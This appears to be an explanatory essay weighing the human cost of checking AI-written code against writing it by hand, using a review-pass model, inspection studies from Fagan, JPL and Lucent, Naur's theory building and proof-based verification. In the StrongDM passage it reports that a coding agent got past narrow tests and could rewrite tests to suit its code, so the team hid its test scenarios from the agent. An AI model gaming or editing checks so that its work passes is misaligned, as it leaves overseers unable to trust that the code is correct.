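# When writing code yourself is cheaper than verifying what an AI wrote

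## What writing code costs and what checking it costs

Software companies have long had one person write code and colleagues check it before customers depend on it. AI systems now do much of the writing. At the leading AI labs, they write most new code, and engineers spend more of their day checking it. Companies use AI this way to save human time, but for some components (parts of a system with their own job and boundary, such as a parser or an access policy), checking the AI's version well enough may take people more hours than writing the component themselves.

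Checking code used to take less effort than writing it. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace with writing without anyone planning it. An AI can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that AI tools had raised coding activity by 180% but finished releases by only 30%. They attributed the gap to the human steps that come after the writing.

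### How a change reaches its users

Work on a change begins with a specification, a statement of what the code must do. Most specifications are a few sentences of prose that leave some behavior undefined. Suppose a shop wants its website to list a customer's orders five to a page. That description doesn't establish whether page numbers start at zero or one, so a program that asks for "page 1" of ten orders could get orders 6 to 10 or orders 1 to 5. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) settles a similar case with a short scenario that a machine can run: given ten items and a page size of five, a request for page 1 must return items 6 to 10. Code that returns anything else fails. Such scenarios take time to write, and someone has to know the right answer first.

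The author then writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code untouched. When the code seems ready, the author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues can then see the changed lines and the results of automatic checks, and comment on each changed line.

Most of those checks are tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with what should come out. Engineers keep their tests alongside the code, so a machine can rerun all of them on every pull request for very little money. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so they can miss defects, which are flaws that make the code do something it should not or fail to do something it should.

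So people also read the code, which engineers call review. Google requires review for almost every change. The author sends the change to one or more colleagues, who comment on particular lines, and the author revises it until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". Before the author can merge it, an owner of that part of the code base and someone the company has trained in the programming language's style must also approve it, though one person often fills all three roles. Microsoft tells reviewers in its *Reviewer Guidance* to read every changed line. Review is partly meant to catch defects, but Google's engineers care more about whether anyone besides the author can understand the code, since colleagues will read it many more times than anyone writes it.

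A coding agent takes over the middle of this chain. Earlier AI tools completed a line or a block while the programmer typed. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) defines coding agents as tools that take on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and operate compilers, test tools and version control along the way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that works in a loop. To fix failing tests, Claude Code runs them, reads the error output, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. The user can interrupt it at any point. Other agents work unattended. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* explains that an engineer can assign a task to the agent, which edits a branch, runs the tests and can open a pull request.

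That leaves people to say what they want and check whether they got it. In the simplest arrangement in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent hands back code it has already tested, and the person checks it and writes the next prompt. The corrections can be substantial. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier findings that most of Claude Code's pull requests get merged, but nearly half only after human revision. It also cites a finding that most AI-generated pull requests get no human review.

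### The break-even comparison

A team that merges code unread saves hours now and takes on whatever losses the defects cause later. Any comparison between a human author and an AI one has to count both. For code that a person writes, the total is

W + V + E × L

where W is the hours spent writing, V the hours people spend verifying (reading, testing, running, occasionally proving), E the number of defects one should expect to remain afterwards, and L the average loss from each of them, converted into hours so that everything adds up. For code that an AI writes, the total is

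S + V + E × L

where S is the hours a person spends specifying the task, prompting the agent and correcting it. V and E mean the same thing on both routes but will usually have different values. The comparison is fair only if both routes end at the same standard of remaining defects. Otherwise anyone can make the AI route look cheap by stopping the checks early.

The cost of checking, V, includes more than a reviewer's reading time. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, reports that a change at Google takes about 60 minutes of its author's attention between being sent for review and being merged. Bhati calls the total cost of assuring AI-written code a "Verification Tax" and includes in it test machines, security analysis, rework and the failures that checks miss.

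S is easy to underestimate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test in which a large AI model handed coding work to a smaller one. The large model's bill was $0.1856 when it delegated and $0.1293 when it did the work directly. Delegating took 126 seconds, compared with 27 for doing the work directly. Specifying the work, reviewing it and recovering from failures can take more time and money than delegating saves. A human engineer's hours may not follow the same proportions, but an engineer who delegates also spends time on these tasks.

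L corresponds to what Osmani calls the "blast radius". A mistake can break a side project without users and hurt nobody, but the same mistake in a system that handles payments puts money and personal data at risk.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a closely related choice mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker spends effort on doing the task, checking it and redoing whatever turns out wrong, and takes a loss if the task fails. In this model the gain from delegating grows linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can change which is better. The model also separates the worker's interests from the employer's. A reviewer spends the hours in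 V, while the employer bears much of E × L, so light checking can be rational for the reviewer but bad for the employer.

In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker never verifies work done by hand. But human-written code goes through review too, so for software, V belongs on both sides of the comparison.

### Review as a series of passes

To estimate V, suppose the code contains D defects when review begins. Each careful reading, or pass, finds the same share p (the detection rate) of the defects still present, and the author fixes those without adding new ones. After n passes, D(1 − p)^n defects remain.

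In this invented example, a component has 400 lines and reviewers read 200 lines an hour, so each review pass takes two hours. The organisation accepts an average of at most 0.5 remaining defects per component. A human author takes 12 hours to write the component and leaves 4 defects. Reviewers find half the remaining defects in each pass, so they need three passes, and the total is 18 hours. With an AI, writing the component takes 2 hours of a person's time and leaves 8 defects. If reviewers again find half in each pass, they need four passes, and the total is 10 hours. If they find only a quarter in each pass, perhaps because wrong code looks as polished as right code, they need ten passes, and the total is 22 hours.

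| Route | W or S (hours) | D | p | Passes | Review hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 12 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| AI author, defects equally visible | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| AI author, defects harder to see | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 10 | 20 | 22 |

Doubling the number of defects added only one pass, because each pass removes a fixed fraction of them and the number of passes therefore grows with the logarithm of D. At p = 0.5, the AI's code could start with 64 defects, sixteen times the human author's count, and the AI route would still finish in 16 hours. The result is more sensitive to the detection rate. Making the defects harder to see added six more passes and reversed the result, and with 8 defects the two routes tie when p is about 0.3.

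With both routes held to the same standard, the test reduces to whether the hours saved in writing, W − S, exceed the hours of extra review. In the bottom row the AI saves 10 hours of writing and adds 14 of reading. Reading speed matters a good deal here. At 400 lines an hour the AI route wins even with the harder defects, 12 hours to 15; at 100 lines an hour it loses, 42 to 24. (This supposes that people who read faster still find the same share, which is a large thing to suppose.)

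The standard of 0.5 defects implies a judgement about L, the hours lost to each remaining defect. If reviewers on both routes instead stop once another pass would take more time than it saves, then with the harder defects the AI route takes fewer hours in total, including losses, as long as L is below about 4.3 hours. Above that, writing the code by hand takes fewer hours, and the gap widens as L increases. An organisation that can tolerate occasional failures therefore has little reason to write this component by hand.

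Code written by a person also needs review, and people who compare "writing it myself" with "checking what the AI wrote" tend to forget the six hours this takes in the top row. Writing the code by hand therefore takes less time overall only in particular circumstances, such as when the person's defects are fewer or easier to see, or when specifying the task takes nearly as long as doing it. With equally visible defects, S, the time spent specifying and correcting, could rise from 2 hours to 10 before the two routes tied. That is most of the 12 hours that writing takes, but it can happen when the hard part is deciding what the component should do.

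The remaining case is that someone needs the understanding that comes from writing the code, such as the engineer who will have to repair the component when it fails. Reviewers gain some of that understanding too. If it is not enough, the organisation can teach the engineer the AI's code. This is better than having the engineer write the component only if the teaching takes less than eight hours, the difference between 10 and 18.

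### When reviewers miss the same defects

A weakness of the pass model is that p changes from one pass to the next. In *Estimating the Number of Faults Remaining in Software Code Documents*, Harel and Kantorowitz counted defects pass by pass in five critical modules of a communications driver written by experienced engineers. The programmer and the team leader read a module together for about an hour, the programmer fixed the defects they had found, and they met again a week or two later. Eighteen months of testing and customer use then revealed the defects they had missed. In the first module, successive passes found 14, 5, 3 and 1 defects, or 50%, 36%, 33% and 17% of those present at the time, and testing found 5 more. Across all five modules, three passes left 30 of 129 defects, whereas a constant detection rate of 50% would have left 16.

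Early passes find the easiest defects. Harel and Kantorowitz assume that the chance of finding a defect in one pass is spread evenly between 1, for the most obvious defects, and 0, for the most obscure. If the code starts with D defects, an average of D/(n + 1) remain after n passes. For their five modules, this formula predicts 32 remaining defects after three passes.

Applying this rule to the 400-line example reverses the result. The first pass still finds half the defects on either route, but the human author's code now needs 7 passes and the AI's needs 15, because doubling the defects roughly doubles the number of passes instead of adding one. The human route therefore takes 26 hours and the AI route 32, even though the AI's defects are no harder to see. The rule has little support for this many passes, since no module in the data went through more than five.

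The problem extends beyond one project. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that multiplying miss rates together, as the pass model does, understates the defects that remain unless every defect is equally hard to find, in which case it is exact. Call the chance that one pass misses a given defect θ. After two passes, the expected share of defects left is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ across defects. The pass model omits the variance, which is never negative. This happens even if the two reviewers don't share habits or talk to each other, because a defect the first one missed is probably a hard one, and the second is more likely to miss it too. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*,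 compared statistical methods for estimating what inspectors have missed, and likewise recommend one that allows some defects to be easier to find than others.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the proof with an experiment in which 27 students read two railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. A single reading missed 42.6% of the faults on average. If a second reading missed faults independently of the first, the two together would miss about 18%, but the fault-by-fault results imply 24.4%. One fault was missed by 81% of the readers and another by none.

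A second group of 36 students tested the same programs instead of reading them. They did slightly worse, missing 48.3% of the faults. But one reading followed by one round of testing would leave only 18.9%, less than two readings would, because the two methods tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed. A sensible team would therefore switch methods long before its fifteenth pass, so the long review times above overstate the time needed to check AI-written code wherever a good second method exists.

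Switching to an AI reviewer and running it many times helps less than one might hope. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI reviewer read 110 defective programs that had passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of them, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. The eight readings also raised false alarms on 16% of a set of correct programs.

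Some defects have a detection rate p of zero for every available reviewer, so D(1 − p)^n stays at D no matter how many passes the reviewers make. Zietsman planted one in a medical records program, where a diagnosis-coding rule forbids using the external cause of an injury as the principal diagnosis. AI reviewers from four companies, two of them built on models from the same developer, each read the code five times without being given the rule, and all twenty readings missed the defect. A scenario that stated the rule caught it, though Zietsman had written the scenario with that defect in mind.

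## The cases for reviewing, for writing and for machine checking

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do because they use different numbers. Some engineers have AI write the code and people review it. Others want people to write any component that people will later have to understand. A few teams have stopped reading code and use that time for specifications, tests and monitoring.

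### Let the AI write and have people review

The argument for review rests on the common experience that a good answer is easier to recognise than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, because it needs only one multiplication. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI can still be useful if checking an answer takes far less effort than producing one.

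Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, based part of a research plan on the same idea. In the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and gives everyday examples. A shopper can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Companies judge an employee's work in much less time than the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be close to random. Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. Even so, separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

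That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreeing that a paper is good is also easier than finding the one wrong step in it, which is closer to what a code reviewer has to do.

Leike deals with code directly in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). People are not very good at finding bugs in a large code base, Leike says, which is why so much software has them. But if a second AI points to a line and gives an input on which that line goes wrong, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. Leike's essay cites an early success with this kind of help, in which people found 50% more flaws when a model wrote critiques for them. They were judging summaries of text, so the figure may not carry over to code. If it did, it would matter a good deal.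 In the 400-line example, raising the detection rate for the AI's harder defects by half, from 0.25 to 0.375, cuts ten passes to six and brings the AI route down from 22 hours to 14. The same help would shorten review of the human author's code too, but only from 18 hours to 16. (Both figures suppose that the detection rate holds steady from pass to pass, which is generous.)

Preparation can also make checking easier. The AI researcher Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that someone with the answer key can quickly mark a competition problem. Similarly, a programmer with a broad set of tests can check a solution without having to read it. Wei's example from software is Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see that it works.

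A layperson can see that the photos load, but won't find out whether a private account stays private by trying the site for ten minutes. Wei acknowledges that for some data processing programs, following and verifying someone else's code takes just as long as writing the solution yourself.

Wei, who is mainly interested in training, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, because training needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Wei calls this the "verifier's law". If the law holds for software, AI has had the least useful practice on the components that are hardest to check. In the break-even comparison, those components may therefore start with more defects as well as need more review per defect.

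For day-to-day work, Osmani concludes that review is now "the most leveraged skill in software". Osmani uses AI tools to sort incoming pull requests before reading them, to focus the reading where it matters most. Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Programming*, describes the same division of labour, in which people remain responsible for what the software does and how it works. Fowler distinguishes this from "vibe coding", in which people forget that the code exists.

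### When nobody has a checker

Leike connects the principle to a conjecture in computer science. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, which would make those problems easier to check than to solve. But NP includes only problems that have a quick check, so the conjecture doesn't help with a component that nobody knows how to check.

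The same branch of computer science supplies a counterexample, a kind of problem where an example is easy to produce but may be impossible to verify. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, including whether it meets its specification.

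This is a weaker argument against review than it seems, though, because reviewers don't have to accept whatever program somebody submits. If they can't tell whether the code is right, they can send it back and ask for something simpler, or for evidence. Many websites, for example, don't let visitors post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of it is harmless. They accept a simpler notation that leaves out the dangerous parts. An organisation could similarly restrict what its AI may write. This only deals with code that looks doubtful, because reviewers won't send back wrong code that looks fine.

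Leike's example of the pointed-out bug fits the analogy with factoring because a bug is hard to find but quick to confirm. A reviewer needs only one input that produces a wrong result. The analogy doesn't extend to the claim that code is correct, because confirming that means accounting for every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. An AI assistant that finds ten genuine defects has improved the component, but nobody can tell from those ten how many remain. Dong's eight AI readings missed most of the defective programs, but they would have seemed productive to anyone who saw only the ones they caught.

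Leike, one of the leading advocates of review, concedes much of the case for having a human write the code. In the essay, Leike asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, perhaps because it might contain a trojan, an attack hidden in code that looks useful. In that case, Leike writes, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

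Both arguments therefore depend on whether a checker exists, which varies among real components. Engineers use the term "oracle" for an easy way to tell whether an output is right. A sorting function has an excellent oracle, since a few lines of code can confirm that the items are in order and none is missing. A policy that sets which employees may open which files has no oracle until someone has worked out who should have access, and by then much of the work of writing the policy is done.

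### Write what you must understand

Someone writing code can stick to methods they know well and avoid constructions whose behavior they aren't sure of. A reviewer doesn't have this advantage and has to understand whatever the author chose to use. This is also true when the author is a colleague, but a colleague has usually read the same code and sat through the same meetings as the reviewer.

The best-known argument for writing code in order to understand it comes from *Programming as Theory Building*, by the Danish computer scientist Naur (1985). Because programs have to change as people's demands on them change, Naur concludes that the primary aim of programming is "not to produce programs" but to have programmers build theories of how the program solves the problem at hand. Such a theory lets an engineer explain why a part is the way it is and see where a new feature belongs. The theory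 is in programmers' heads and the code records only part of it, so an organisation can keep all the code and still lose the theory when those people leave. *Naur vs LLMs* quotes Naur's explanation that programs decay when programmers modify the text without a proper grasp of the theory.

If Naur is right, an organisation that merges a component written by an AI has the code but not the theory behind it, because no one on the staff ever held that theory. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke accepts Naur's view and calls the software "merely a by-product" of the knowledge in the engineer's mind. Goedecke adds that having the code isn't enough to change a program, because people first have to read it carefully enough to build a mental model of what it does and how.

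But Goedecke is describing someone who gets the theory by reading. Engineers often take over components from people who have left, slowly and with complaints, so it must be possible to recover the theory from code. Osmani recalls that teams used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Naur's argument therefore favours a human author when building the theory from finished code takes longer than building it by writing, and when someone will need the theory. Nobody needs one for a script that a team runs once and throws away.

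Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, argues for writing code yourself on the basis of cost. In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Berry (2025) takes it as long established that correcting a program costs ten times as much as writing it correctly. Berry had seen reports that at least a quarter of ChatGPT's code was wrong. At ten times the cost, correcting that quarter would cost 2.5 times as much as writing all the code from scratch. Berry expects the true figure to be higher, because the tenfold cost comes from teams correcting their own code. People correcting code from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have to study it first, without knowing what defects it has, if any. Berry hypothesizes that correcting an LLM's code will cost a group significantly more than correcting code they wrote themselves for the same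 requirements.

Berry says that this is a theory that needs testing, and that a sound experiment would be very difficult to run. The closest thing to data in Berry's argument is a set of records kept by Saranyan Vigraham, a director of engineering at Meta, on eight development tasks in which AI did between 10% and 80% of the work. From 50% upwards, bugs and the time spent fixing them rose with the AI's share. But Berry notes that the tasks with more AI also involved complex logic and awkward edge cases, while those with less AI were things like boilerplate, so the records can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of harder work.

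The 2.5 figure also depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the code is wrong. If correcting code takes ten times the effort of writing it, correction takes less effort than writing when less than a tenth of the code is wrong, and only a fifth as much when 2% is wrong. Berry's figure dates from when people pasted code out of ChatGPT. Coding agents now run the tests and fix many of their own mistakes before a person sees the code, although someone still has to find the mistakes that the tests miss. The hypothesis could also be true even if the human route takes more work overall, because it compares only the effort of correction and leaves out the writing. In the 400-line example, checking the AI's code could take 12 hours, twice as long as checking the human author's code, and the AI route would still take 14 hours in total, against 18 for the human route.

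In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives reasons to think reviewers will do worse than they realise. Suppose an engineer has to change a system they don't know. Without AI, they must understand the code first or the change won't work, so the task tests their understanding. Spinellis calls this a control gate. With AI, the engineer receives a change that already passes its tests, and nobody else checks whether they understand it.

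People are poor judges of that. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because judging the work takes the same skill as doing it, and infers that junior programmers are most at risk. Spinellis also cites the "illusion of explanatory depth". When researchers asked students to explain how devices such as can openers and photocopiers work, the students understood them much less well than they had thought. The same may well be true of code, though the experiment tested devices rather than software and didn't involve any programmers.

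Spinellis also argues that defects in AI-written code are harder to notice. Human programmers go wrong in many ways, through slips, overconfidence or a misread specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing. An LLM builds its code from the most probable next pieces, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the well-documented tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little. If Spinellis is right, the detection rate is lower for AI-written code in particular, and a lower detection rate is what reversed the result in the bottom row of the table. Spinellis still advises reviewers to be more vigilant and doesn't recommend that people go back to writing the code themselves.

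### Stop reading and build checks

If reading is slow and reviewers are overconfident, one response is for people to stop reading the code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a team at the security software company StrongDM whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code.

The team relied on tests at first, but its agent found ways around them. Code that always returns "true" will pass a narrowly written test, and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to suit the code. So the team wrote scenarios that each follow a user through a whole task, and kept many of them outside the code base, where the agent couldn't see them. An AI judges the results, and the team tracks what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also had agents build working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It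 can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) visited StrongDM's AI team three months after it started. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking* compares the team's method to aggressive testing by an outside company, which is expensive and very effective. Willison was also struck that the team had chosen to build software that manages user permissions, since security software is about the last place anyone would expect unreviewed AI code.

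Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, argues more generally that no number of human reviews ever guaranteed a release without bugs. Teams always had to decide how many passes a change was worth, and AI has made passes very cheap. Martin has several different AI models review each change and reads neither the code nor the tests, but still writes the requirements and tries out the finished software as a user would. For a service that reports football scores, that means checking that the scores match the games, that replies come back within 200 milliseconds and that no passwords have leaked into the logs. Martin acknowledges that people used to learn the code base through review, and that a team that gives it up has to find them another way to learn.

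Checks can also continue after release. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends methods that engineers who run large services already use. They release a change to a small group of users, watch for anything unusual and automatically undo the change if something goes wrong. This lowers L in the break-even comparison without changing the number of defects, which can be enough to change which route takes less time. In the 400-line example with the harder defects, the tipping point is an average loss of about 4.3 hours, so a team that cuts its average loss from eight hours to one crosses it.

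The most ambitious version of this approach replaces tests with mathematical proof. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) argues that an AI should have to prove that its code meets a formal specification, one precise enough for a machine to check. A program of a few thousand lines checks every step of the proof. People have to trust that program and the specification, but they can ignore how the AI wrote the code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* introduces the name "vericoding" for this. De Moura, who created the proof language Lean and so has a stake in this, argues that writing a specification is easier than writing the optimised code. As a shortcut, a person and an AI can write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI can then write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result.

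De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote it in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Someone still has to ask whether that is the right thing to prove. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. Claude's version passed zlib's existing tests, so there is no reason to think it does this, but the theorem alone doesn't rule it out.

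A proof or a test therefore moves human work out of V and into S, from checking the code to stating what it should do. The amount of work depends on the component. Writing down exactly what a piece of software must do, in a language a machine can check, can take as long as writing the software, and people often don't know what they want that precisely. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* makes the fair reply that a request doesn't have to settle every detail. If someone asks for a text box that converts distances and is happy with whatever the AI makes, the request was precise enough, even though it left open whether to multiply by 1.6 or 1.609. This works when the person can tell by looking whether the result is what they want, but a mistake in an access policy may go unnoticed for months.

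Deciding what to check also takes judgement. The programmer Keles suggests that two people would never come up with exactly the same tests for the same system. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* warns that tests the AI writes for its own code may only confirm the assumptions that went into it. Using several AI models helps, but Martin admits that they can all agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. Much the same happened with Zietsman's medical records program, which broke a rule that its AI reviewers had never been given. Repeating the cycle of writing, testing and fixing doesn't solve this, because each round removes defects that the checks can reveal, and the defects that remain are increasingly ones that no check covers.

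Monitoring has a similar gap, because it catches only failures that somebody notices. Customers complain within minutes when a payment page crashes, but a stranger who can read a file because of a faulty access policy is unlikely to report it. Undoing the change doesn't make the file secret again, so L stays high for such a component however quickly the team can roll back.

The method also costs money. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room for improvement, which Willison calculates is $20,000 a month. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, $1,000 would buy ten hours a day, more than most engineers work. The method therefore pays only if each engineer does the work of several. McCarthy reports how many scenarios the team can run, but not how many defects customers later found, so it is hard to tell whether the engineers are that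 productive.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) uses StrongDM as an example to argue that the approach inverts how responsibility for software behavior is assigned, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. That isn't evidence that the software is worse, but a court or regulator may add to L if an organisation can't name anyone who understood a component before release.

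### Five questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about quantities that someone could measure.

1. What share of the defects does an hour of review find? A low share doesn't by itself favour human authors. If reviewers found only a quarter of the remaining defects per pass in anybody's code, the human route in the 400-line example would take 28 hours and the AI route 22. Poor review is a better argument for machine checks than for writing by hand.

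2. How long does it take to understand code that someone else wrote, well enough to repair or extend it? Naur's argument needs this to take longer than the AI saves.

3. Is AI-written code harder to check than a colleague's? Berry and Spinellis both think so, and their case depends on it more than on anything else.

4. Do the hours saved in writing survive review? This is the break-even comparison itself, measured on real teams from the first prompt to the finished change. An answer would show which route is cheaper on average, even if nobody could say why. Averages can hide a lot, however, and a team that saves time on nine components may lose it on the tenth.

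5. How far can machines do the checking? If tests, proofs and AI reviewers catch most of what people catch, and people can write the specifications in less time than the code, the choice between reading and writing matters much less. If they can do so only for components like zlib, with a clear published format and an obvious property to prove, then the components without an oracle still need a person either to read the code or to write it.

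## How many defects an hour of human review finds

In studies since the 1970s, code reviewers have found about 0.5 to 15 defects an hour. Much of the variation comes from differences in the code, what counted as a defect, and how many people took part. Fewer studies measured the share of the code's defects that reviewers found, which is needed for the break-even comparison.

### Formal inspections

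Code review used to mean a meeting in which everyone had a role. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the method that IBM used. About four people take part, including the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each studies the code alone, and then they go through it together while one of them paraphrases it aloud. They write down each error without discussing how to fix it. The coder fixes the errors afterwards, and the moderator checks that all of them were fixed.

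At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers used the method on a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code together found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing by the developers found 8 more, and acceptance tests and six months of use revealed no others, so the inspections found 82% of the known errors. The reading speeds Fagan gives imply between 1.3 and 2.1 errors per person-hour, depending on whether five or three people took part.

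That is one small program, and the inspectors inspected it twice, first the design and then the code. In a systems programming project, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors that people reported during development, so the code inspection alone must have found fewer. Fagan warns that the results depend on many factors and may not be representative.

For systems code, Fagan suggests planning inspections at 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. With four people, that comes to about 59 person-hours per thousand lines, not counting time spent fixing defects. A 400-line component would take more than 23 person-hours to inspect, nearly twice the 12 hours the human author in the earlier example needed to write it.

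NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds interplanetary spacecraft, adopted Fagan's inspection method in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops) covers JPL's first 203 inspections. Only 34 of these were of source code, and the rest were of requirements, designs and test plans. On average, an inspection took five people a combined 28 hours and found 4 major defects and 13 minor ones. Reviewers found about 0.9 defects per staff hour, or one every 1.1 hours, and fixing each defect took another half hour.

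JPL classed a defect as major if it would make the system fail in operation or stop it from meeting a requirement. The same inspection time yielded one major defect every four and a half hours. Kelly, Sherif and Hops still consider inspection efficient, because JPL projects had recently spent 5 to 17 hours fixing each defect found in formal testing. This comparison somewhat overstates inspection's advantage, because three quarters of the defects inspectors found were minor, and some of those might never have caused trouble in a test.

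A later study, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), followed a team at Lucent Technologies that was writing a compiler for the programmers of its 5ESS telephone switch. Over 18 months the team held 88 inspections. For each one, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code. For every thousand lines of code, the median inspection took 22 person-hours and found 12 defects, or roughly one defect for every two person-hours.

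At Lucent, two reviewers found as many defects as four, and one reviewer found fewer. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two didn't help either. Extra reviewers should have helped, because reviewers who prepared separately seldom found the same defects. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger meetings dismissed more of the issues reviewers brought to them, possibly including some real defects. At JPL, inspection teams also found more than single readers did, about three times as many defects per page, although the two groups read different code.

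Ordinary inspections at the time took more hours than those in the experiment. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on the Lucent work and several related experiments, gives the usual effort as 20 person-hours for 300 to 350 lines, not counting setup or rework. That is about 60 person-hours per thousand lines, almost the same as Fagan's planning figure. A normal inspection of the switch's software had four or more participants, while many teams in the experiment were smaller.

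According to the slides, the number of reviewers and the way they were organised explained about 2% of the variation in how many defects inspections found. The code and the particular people reading it explained about half, with reviewer expertise the best explanation so far. An organisation therefore can't take its detection rate from a published study and has to measure its own reviewers on code whose defects are already known.

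### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, studied 32 professionals from NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, who had ten years' experience on average. They worked on three programs of 147 to 365 lines with 28 known faults in total, most of them made by the original programmers. Each person read one program, tested another against its specification, and tested the third with inputs chosen to run every statement.

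The readers worked from code without comments, using a technique called stepwise abstraction. They worked out what each small piece of code did, combined the pieces until they could say what the whole program did, and compared that with the specification. They found 3.33 faults an hour and about 60% of the faults in a program. The two kinds of testing found 1.84 and 1.82 faults an hour, and about 50% and 39% of the faults.

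Rates varied widely between people. Among the professionals, they ranged from zero to 14 faults an hour, and the standard deviation for readers was larger than their average. One group of 13 students found fewer faults by reading (0.58 an hour) than by testing (about 1.2), though a difference that size could have been chance in so small a group.

People often cite figures of 3.3 and 1.8 defects an hour from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast* credits them to a 1987 article by Card, McGarry and Page. Basili and Selby worked with the same laboratory and their figures round to the same numbers, so both sets of figures probably come from one experiment and shouldn't be counted as two.

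Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. On average they guessed 75%, but they had found 50%. Those who read the code judged best, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with their results. The guesses of those who tested against the specification were unrelated to their results. Judging this accurately is an advantage of reading, because someone has to decide whether the code needs another pass. Yet in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (1997), Basili recalls that over 90% of the participants thought afterward that testing against the specification had worked best.

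The laboratory then made reading part of its normal process, but to Basili's surprise this had very little effect on defects. Developers may have read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. A further experiment supported this explanation, because people who knew they could not test afterwards read more effectively.

NASA next tried an approach called Cleanroom, in which developers have to read their code and leave the testing to someone else. On the first project, a 40,000-line system, developers spent about half their coding time reading instead of the usual tenth. Failures in testing fell by 25% and productivity rose by about 30%. This was a single project without a control group, and Cleanroom changes more than how much developers read. Two developers read all the code, and only 26% of the faults were found by both, so the second reader caught many that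 the first had missed.

### Lighter reviews at Cisco

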